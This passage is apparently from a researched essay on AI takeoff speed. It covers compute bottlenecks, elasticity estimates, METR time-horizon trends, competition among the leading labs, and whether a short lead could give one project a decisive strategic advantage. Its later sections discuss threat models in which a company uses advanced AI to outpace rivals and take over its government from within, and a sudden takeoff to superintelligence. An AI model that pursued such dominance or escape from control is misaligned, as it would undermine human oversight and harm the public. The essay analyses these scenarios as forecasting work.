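Two of his assumptions no longer hold. Leading companies own far more computers than one copy of a model needs, and researchers usually try an idea on a small model first. If each test needs a thousandth of the hardware, all 1,000 can run at once and the round takes 12 hours.

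Hertling was too optimistic about full-size tests. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and at three months each, 1,000 full-size tests in a row would take 250 years. Companies can run only a few and have to estimate the results of the rest from smaller tests.

Small tests can understate how much an idea would help at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing language. With about 10^15 arithmetic operations, the transformer did as well as an LSTM given 6 times as much computing. With 10^17 operations, the LSTM needed 28 times as much, and at the scale of the first transformers in 2017 it would have needed about 91 times as much. The smaller test would have picked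 the right design but understated its advantage by a factor of about 15. A researcher choosing among 1,000 ideas could easily pass over one whose advantage starts out smaller. Henry Josephson, in a guest post for Epoch AI, called it a key crux whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones.

### Replacing computers with thought

Economists have a formula for cases like this, in which output depends on two inputs that can partly replace each other:

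Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labor (human or AI), Y is the research effort they produce together, and a is the weight on computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily computing and labor can replace each other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a company that wants the same output at the lowest cost raises its ratio of computing to labor by about σ percent.

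If the weights are equal and K stays at 1, an elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, and the formula becomes Y = 2/(1 + 1/L). A hundred times as many researchers then raise output from 1 to 1.98, and even unlimited researchers raise it only to 2. With an elasticity of 1, the formula is the square root of K × L, so a hundredfold increase in researchers gives ten times the output.

| Elasticity | 100 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
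|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 266 | 250,000 | No limit |

Below an elasticity of 1, output has a ceiling that no number of researchers can raise, however clever they are.

The large columns matter because AI could multiply research labor very quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's models. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low estimate would be about a thousandfold increase. This is a version of Bostrom's hardware overhang in which the unused stock is the chips bought to serve customers.

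A company cannot use the same chip for everything at once, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computing power used to run experiments, run AI researchers and train the next model, and treats a shortage of any of the three as a possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a condition for accelerating progress that concerns how fast AI takes over human tasks, but it deliberately leaves out experiments, so meeting that condition is not enough if experiments are scarce.

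### Attempts to measure the elasticity

The most direct estimate of σ comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they estimated σ from how far the companies shifted from staff toward computers as this happened.

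They did this in two ways and got opposite answers. When they treated raw computing power as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that researchers can replace computers easily. They then supposed that research needs experiments close in size to the largest models. Such experiments cost more as models grow, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

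The estimates imply very different conditions for an intelligence explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires r, the returns to research, to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labor has to exceed 1, so with equal weights r has to exceed 2. If it is below 1, progress on fixed hardware can lead to an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a constant team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

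Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio that *The Information* had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most. If research computing is always a third of training computing, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes, so the data cannot show how companies respond to a change in that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

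The first estimate also varies with the data and method. It was 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onward, and 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. Even with unlimited researchers, research would hit a ceiling at 0.89 but not at 1.49.

A second attempt the same year did not use the elasticity. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied how AI progress would change if companies expanded their computing more slowly. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete. In their model, growth in computing drives progress in algorithms, so slower growth in computing slows both. The model assumes that an explosion in software alone cannot happen,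 so it is not evidence against one. It does show how much forecasts of AI progress depend on whether past progress in algorithms came from people's ideas or from the growing number of experiments they could run.

### Why the limit might come late

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, responds to an argument that Epoch AI made from economic data. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labor and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson calculated that an elasticity of about 0.7 would cap software progress at roughly six times its present speed. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply caps between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

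Davidson thinks AI research has a higher elasticity than a factory. A company that makes washing machines cannot learn much from building a tiny one, but AI researchers can run small experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early. They can also improve a model with few experiments, for example by building better tools around it. Research can progress if any one of these methods works, whereas the formula describes a process limited by its scarcest input.

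The economic estimates also rely on data from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital typically varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply it thousands or millions of times. The data measure the number of workers but not how clever they are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.

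His best historical argument concerns full-size experiments. Over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of full-size experiments the world could run fell sharply. Progress in algorithms did not slow down, as it should have if these experiments had been the scarce input. But the same history is consistent with a milder limit, because companies were also hiring many more researchers and learning to get more out of small tests.

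Whitfill and Wu add that small experiments would get around the limit on computing power permanently only if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests. If researchers learn to predict a full-size result from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful tests, but they gain this only once. If models keep growing and the ratio stays at a thousandth, experiments become scarce again.

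Davidson also suggests that companies could reorganize research to use more thinking and less computing, and that AI might make this change in days or weeks. In the extreme case, enough AIs could work through an experiment's arithmetic themselves instead of running the experiment. He grants that this is not feasible. It would also waste computing power, the scarce input, because the AIs themselves run on chips and would use far more of them than the experiment does.

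Davidson concluded that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. The exact value within that range matters little at first. With 100 times the researchers, research goes 6 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 10 times as fast if it is 1. With a million times the researchers, it goes 24 or 1,000 times as fast. Davidson therefore expected limits on computing to matter mainly in the late stages. He defined a software explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training computing within a year on existing hardware, and put the chance of one at 10 to 40 percent.

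### What the companies' own figures suggest

METR had ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed out that the company could also have expanded the computing it uses for experiments. He borrowed a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, which has an elasticity of 1. If AI doubles researchers' productivity and computing stays fixed, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research computing, progress becomes twice as fast.

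A company in that position has good reason to buy the extra computing, because its researchers now have more ideas than they can test. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli estimates that 44 percent came from AI and the other 36 percent from the added computing. This estimate assumes that Anthropic can keep buying computing at a constant price. If each doubling made computing about 2.5 times as expensive, the company would buy much less, and AI's share could return to 80 percent.

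The weights matter as much as the elasticity. Barlark also reports Epoch AI's estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research computing. If they divide their money sensibly, labor's weight is below half. At an elasticity of 0.83, cutting that weight from a half to a quarter lowers the ceiling from 32 times to about 4. Davidson assumed equal weights throughout, so the bottleneck he expected late could arrive much earlier.

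Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Little of this goes into the final training of any one model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that public estimates had usually been too high and that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a commenter there noted that the largest Claude models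 may have used more than 10^26 operations. If a chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, a little over 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing that quarter.

Kaplan's data also suggest that a company doesn't have to train each new model from scratch. He published pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. Much of the gain came after pretraining, so the three-month training run is less of an obstacle than it looks.

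Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with smaller training runs if a company needs a great many experiments to find an algorithm that reduces the computing needed for the final run. In that case, the computing used for training leaves out what the experiments used. Sam McCandlish drew a different lesson, that progress might keep accelerating as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

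OpenAI's experience is similarly mixed. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributed an unusually fast fall in its models' loss in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. But Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, observed that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and he expected AI to uncover many of them, perhaps as soon as 2027. If such an idea needed little computing power to test, more thinking could have found it without more chips.

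### Chips, power and laboratories

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes three loops: AI writes better software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. The software loop is the fastest and the only one that can run without waiting for factories.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times. The leading companies have increased their computing capacity faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI warns that this cannot continue once they have most of the chips, because their growth will then depend on total production, and spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

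Power is a more distant limit on any single training run. In March 2025 Forethought estimated that the largest runs could grow another 10,000-fold before power and other inputs limited them. That would take six years at the growth rate of the time, about 4.5-fold a year. Going by Kaplan's figures, companies may not need runs nearly so large.

Experiments on the physical world are slower still. Forethought expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, least. If a drug takes ten years to reach patients and clinical trials account for seven of those years, an AI that did everything else instantly would still need seven years. Such delays limit what a very capable AI could do for medicine, but they have little effect on the speed of takeoff, because AI research needs chips rather than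 clinical trials. A scenario like Yudkowsky's, in which the AI goes on to build molecular machines, does depend on laboratories.

### How long software could accelerate alone

The elasticity formula and the growth equation behind r together give a rough answer. The derivation here is original. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so research labor grows in step with software efficiency, and labor and computing start with equal weight. Let r be the returns to adding researchers at that moment, with computing held constant. If σ is below 1, each further doubling of researchers adds less to output than the one before, and r falls. Progress stops accelerating when r reaches 1, by which time software efficiency has multiplied by

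(2r − 1)^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 2 | r starts at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3 times | 6 times |
| 0.71 | 2.3 times | 16 times | 96 times |
| 0.83 | 5.4 times | 243 times | 9,200 times |
| 0.91 | 29 times | 59,000 times | 84 million times |
| 1 | No end | No end | No end |

The starting values of r, 1.2 and 3.6, are the median and the top of the range in Forethought's model of a software explosion. If r starts at the median and the elasticity is 0.83, the low end of Davidson's range, progress begins to slow after only a fivefold gain. So the limit comes late only if r starts well above 1. Davidson's comparison of output does not show this, because research can keep getting faster in absolute terms while ideas get harder to find at an even faster rate.

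If the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, the fivefold gain takes less than two and a half months, and the 9,200-fold gain at an r of 3.6 takes less than 14 months. Progress then slows from its peak but stays faster than at the start for some time. Assuming fixed hardware is reasonable over a few months, since computing capacity that grows 2.6-fold a year grows by about 27 percent in a quarter. The assumption is badly wrong over several years, and new chips would keep progress going after gains from software alone had begun to slow.

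These are moderate takeoffs in Bostrom's sense. For the same gains to arrive within days, the first doubling would have to take a day or less, and a model that takes three months to train cannot be replaced that often. Even the two-and-a-half-month acceleration would end before a successor could be trained from scratch, so all of it would have to come from running existing models more efficiently and training them further.

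## Whether capability has jumped and whether one project has pulled ahead

AI has improved enormously since 2014, but it has not gone from well below human ability to far above it in a single leap. As Tomasik and Grace expected, developers used up much of the internet's text and spent heavily on chips while their models were still far weaker than people. Still, progress has been much faster than most defenders of a gradual takeoff expected, and several companies have shared in it.

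### The record since 2014

Until about a decade ago, machines could not do many things that most people did easily, as Karnofsky (2025) recalls in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*. They could not reliably name the object in a photograph, transcribe speech or work out what an ambiguous sentence meant. AI has since matched people on the long-standing tests of all three. Newer tests compare AI with experts, and it has caught up on many of them much sooner than people expected.

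METR's time horizon is a scale with no fixed ceiling. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people needed, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less than a person would take.

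The task lengths below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Release | Length of task | Time per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022, in ChatGPT | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 1.3 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

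Only the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 looks like a jump, and that is partly due to release dates, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 months before it launched ChatGPT. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time at about 4.3 months for models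 since 2023 and 6.5 months for the whole record since 2019. If the latest pace continued, then in about 20 months AI would be finishing tasks that take a person a working year.

Even people who follow the measure closely have guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A working week is about 40 hours, so the outcome is near the top of her forecast range, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

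These figures describe a fast exponential trend. In an explosion, each doubling would take less time than the last. METR tested a curve with shrinking doubling times on models released up to March 2025, and a plain exponential fitted much better. Doublings have come faster since then, but the newest measurements are too noisy to show whether doubling times will keep shrinking.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

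### How a smooth trend can look like a jump

A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months is consistent with steady improvement. If the odds that an agent matches the professional had grown at a constant rate, the score would have been about 5.5 percent a quarter of the way through the period, 12 percent at the midpoint and 23.5 percent after three quarters. It would have risen 3 points in the first quarter of the period and 18 in the last, so someone who checked only occasionally would have seen almost no progress and then a sudden jump.

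Long projects exaggerate the effect, because one mistake can spoil the whole project. If a project has 50 steps that must all go right, an AI that makes a mistake on 10 percent of steps completes it 0.5 percent of the time. Halving the error rate to 5 percent raises the success rate to 8 percent, and further halvings raise it to 28, 53 and 73 percent. Reliability improves steadily, but for a customer the system goes from useless to useful within two or three halvings.

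Different measures can also give opposite pictures of progress. In 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text. The loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved hugely by GPT-6.2, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Over those first three years, however, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, a 90-fold gain, because the improvement came after pretraining. Someone who tracked only text prediction would have concluded that AI progress was stagnant until 2026 and explosive since. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

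Release schedules also create apparent jumps. A reader who plots only the models Anthropic has released could see one step up at Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. Mowshowitz points out that the step becomes a steeper line when the unreleased models are included. This is the strongest evidence that progress at one company has sped up, but it does not show a discontinuity.

### Why nobody can date human-level AI

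Bostrom dated the start of takeoff to the point when a machine matched the intellectual ability of a representative adult. He did not expect AI's abilities to be so uneven that people would disagree about whether a machine had reached that point.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The company's Fable 5.2 had also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The same month, METR asked leading models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the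 standard it sets for employees, not even the two with the best scores on its general index, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

AI agents' abilities vary widely even within one job. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents succeed by themselves at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involve launching one, and 25 percent of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. Much of this pattern comes from how models are trained. Developers reward correct answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It may take months to confirm that a research direction was a good choice.

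Ramez Naam, whose essays opened the 2014 exchange, uses this unevenness to argue against near-term superintelligence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he compares test results with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, AI handles research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's method are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He accepts that part of the gap was expected, because METR's contractors are new to each task and may take up to ten times as long as an expert who knows the project.

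Naam is right that test scores overstate what AI can do in a working laboratory, and this matters for any forecast that treats a one-month horizon as a month of a researcher's work. His other claim, that real-world ability is also growing much more slowly, is less certain. He measured that growth at an 80 percent success rate between June and October. OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. So at these lower success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. At METR's pace it would have nearly quadrupled, and the published percentages do not show how far past doubling OpenAI got.

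Bostrom predicted that AI would cross the gap between the village idiot and Einstein in perhaps a month. That comparison fails because AI's abilities are so uneven. In mathematics, AI's best subject, the crossing took about four years. The language models of 2022 often got school word problems wrong, and their successors of 2026 prove theorems that defeated the best mathematicians. Four years is very short beside the previous six decades of AI research, but it was long enough for people to watch each stage. In work that depends on judgment, AI has not finished crossing the gap.

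### Hanson's forecasts about time and design

Hanson forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away. He started from AI researchers' own estimates of how far their fields had come and projected the same rate forward, as he explained in an interview with AI Impacts. He also thought that the AI boom at the time looked like earlier ones, and that experienced researchers agreed human-level AI was not close.

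The error came mostly from assuming a steady rate of progress. A hypothetical field that has covered 10 percent of the distance to human level in 20 years needs another 180 years at a constant rate. If the rate doubles every two years, because spending and computing power keep growing, it needs about 12. A reasonable estimate of past progress can therefore lead to a forecast that is wrong by more than a century.

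Hanson had a better record on lumpiness, his word for how much progress arrives in large pieces. He granted that AlphaGo was a lump but thought it was no bigger than others in 70 years of computing. The same seems true of the advances since. Even the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, needed years and a lot of hardware to have its full effect.

Hanson was wrong, though, to think that one design is seldom much better than another. During 2025 the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts in over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to 25 percent. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, it rose from about 10 to 25 percent. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) attributes such gains largely to reasoning models, not larger training runs. This is evidence against Hanson's view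 that most advances in software wait for cheaper hardware, but it isn't conclusive, because reasoning models use far more computing power for each answer.

### How far ahead the leader is

Reasoning models were as large an advance as any since the transformer, but they also spread quickly, giving OpenAI a lead of only months. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in preview in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model and explained how it had trained it. By the time Bengio and colleagues wrote that autumn, every major developer was using the technique.

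The top position keeps moving between companies. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that "everyone is tied at 62" when Fable 5.2 runs at its second-highest setting instead of its highest.

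The gaps are larger on harder work. When Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21. But the odds of success on that index have doubled about every 2.6 months, and at that pace the difference amounts to less than four months of progress. Part of the difference may also reflect Fable 5.2's size and cost, since Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for most tasks, also scored about 21.

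Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by some months. The best of them are Chinese. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo, an open-weight model Amazon released in December 2026, passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. A lag of months means that methods leak or others rediscover them, so a leader cannot count on keeping them to itself for years.

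Public comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, METR saw test scores for three Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. OpenAI's text-prediction figures also include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. Both companies are therefore further ahead of the public than their released products suggest, but since both hold models back, this doesn't show that either is far ahead of the other.

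Companies share some of their methods and withhold others. OpenAI published its text-prediction figures knowing they would help competitors judge its position. Infobae reported that Anthropic cut METR's report to avoid speeding up its competitors. People also carry knowledge between companies. Anthropic, for example, began in 2021 with a group of researchers who had left OpenAI.

Anthropic's recent acceleration could still open a larger gap. If it makes two years of progress in one while a rival continues at the old pace, it gains a year on that rival every year. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, in which case the same data are evidence of a gap closing. The near tie on the Intelligence Index fits his reading better, at least for public models.

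### Whether a short lead could be enough

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a lead of a few months might be decisive during a takeoff, even a gradual one. A lead that short would not have worried anyone during the Industrial Revolution, but Kokotajlo started from Paul Christiano's forecast that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution and run 10 to 100 times faster. Christiano is a safety researcher who expects a gradual takeoff.

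Kokotajlo first claimed that since the Industrial Revolution a 30-year technological lead has often been enough to conquer everyone else. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have beaten the whole world of 1910. If everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is between about four months and three years.

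Kokotajlo next explained how one project could build such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Each project can use every published idea plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with, even though all the others together know more. He saw little reason to think leaks and spying would speed up along with research, since people and institutions would remain much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A project also wouldn't have to sell its secrets to survive, because investors had long tolerated losses at companies such as DeepMind. He saw at least a 30 percent chance that one project would gain the ability to take over.

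The military comparison is weaker than it looks. Germany in 1939 depended on imported oil and ore and on its industrial economy, so an army sent back to 1910 would soon have run out of fuel and spare parts. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed. Kokotajlo answered that technology leaks far more from an entire economy than from one company.

He later found a more serious flaw himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader has 100 secret ideas and its rivals find 50 ideas a year, which puts it two years ahead. If AI makes everyone's research ten times faster, the rivals can find those 100 ideas in about ten weeks, and the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay two years ahead. He compared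 the projects to two cars with a strong wind behind both. When most of the acceleration comes from the wind, both cars go much faster but the distance between them hardly changes, so the gap in seconds shrinks.

The correction greatly weakens the original argument where companies share most of their progress. Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely a takeoff is spread, the less likely an automatic process is to produce dominance. He still held that shorter leads become decisive as progress speeds up, and he thought a company that did 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain the advantage. Christiano agreed that a major nation could pull ahead this way, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company need not fight its government if it can take it over from within, using advanced technology to help with lobbying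 and activism.

The lead of roughly four months on the Remote Labor Index is close to the bottom of his range of 0.3 to 3 years. But progress has not yet reached the speed at which he thought four months would be enough, and when it does, the faster progress will also shorten the lead. His argument now depends on how much of each company's progress comes from its own secrets, which nobody outside the companies can see. If Anthropic's AI is the main cause of its acceleration and its rivals do not have an equally good one, more of the progress is private than it used to be, and the first version of his argument regains some of its strength.

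### The case that the jump is still to come

All of this evidence concerns language models. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks a different kind of AI will eventually replace them and that its takeoff will be sudden. *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (Byrnes, 2025) deliberately returns to the picture that the giant projects of recent years seemed to have refuted.

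Byrnes starts from the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as one fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet with this same design, unmodified, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which mattered on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers have not found. He thinks language models lack it and make up for this with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

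He also expects the new kind of AI to stay unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous. A language model gains ability quickly by imitating human text, then levels off near what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, did in chess and Go. That is hard, but whatever gets a system to human understanding should take it further with little extra work. Byrnes guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. The scenario *AI 2027* allowed millions of person-years for the same step.

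He estimates that a system with human ability at human speed could train from scratch on something like one consumer graphics card, and that training to adult level might take a couple of weeks. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be very low between the first impressive result and superintelligence. The takeoff would therefore be sharp even if AI did none of the research, so evidence about r and experiments is not relevant to it. He expects such AI to arrive in probably 5 to 25 years.

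Byrnes anticipated the reply that somebody would already have found such a profitable idea. He conceded that these breakthroughs are rare but offered exceptions, like wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and suggested that its proof might look simple in hindsight. Alpöge's proof has since removed this example. It also hurts his case, because he had expected language models to remain helpful tools like search engines, not become researchers that could find the new kind of AI themselves. Near the end of the proof, a system outpaced a professional mathematician, which makes it much more than a search engine.

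If language models can do research, finding a better learning algorithm may become one more step in progress that is already under way. Companies with millions of AI researchers would be searching for it and could copy it quickly. Byrnes disagrees with this forecast but says he would hardly care if it were true, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery. This is a fair answer about whether the new AI would be dangerous, but a weaker one about whether the change would be sudden, since the world would already have very capable machines.

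Christiano argues that if extra speed, size and copying are easy ways to improve a machine, developers will use them on systems below human level to make up for other weaknesses, and progress will look smooth. Byrnes answers that a smooth takeoff needs an obstacle that is slow to remove, one that lets a system do impressive things for years but stops it from becoming superintelligent, and he cannot think of one. Known obstacles for language models include data, experiments and work whose quality is hard to check. Whether these apply to a brain-like system depends on how it learns, which nobody knows. The difficulty of checking work is the most likely to remain, because a system learning to run a company can't practice on millions of attempts with clear results, as AlphaZero did with games.

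The brain's existence supports Byrnes's claim that a compact learning algorithm is possible. It is much weaker evidence about whether people are close to finding one, or whether the last part of the search will be short. The small genome limits how long the algorithm's description can be, but the algorithm took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and each brain then takes about two decades to educate.

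Byrnes also made a claim that people can check without finding the algorithm. He wrote that language models would never be able to found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, whatever training or tools their developers added. The failures on judgment at METR and Epoch AI are consistent with this. But he also expected that controlling a new robot without any special research would require the new kind of AI. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots on tasks it was not trained on, and in a simulated test with a two-armed robot it beat most systems built for the purpose. The evidence against him would be stronger if it could learn to control an unfamiliar machine within hours, as a person can, but it has not shown this.

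## Whether society can respond in time

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered three possible durations for a takeoff. He cared about the length because it determines what people can still do once a takeoff has started.

If a takeoff lasts decades, governments can try several approaches and drop the ones that fail. They can train experts, build infrastructure and negotiate treaties, and ordinary people can campaign. Bostrom thought most earlier preparations would be unnecessary in this case, because better ideas would come along. If a takeoff lasts hours or days, people barely have time to discuss it. The most they can manage is a simple act planned in advance, like a president opening the case that holds the nuclear launch codes.

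A takeoff of months or years gives people some chance to respond, but little time to study the problem, test solutions or solve hard cooperation problems. Bostrom thought they could adapt existing laws and agencies but would not have time to create new ones. He also expected turmoil as groups tried to position themselves to gain from the change.

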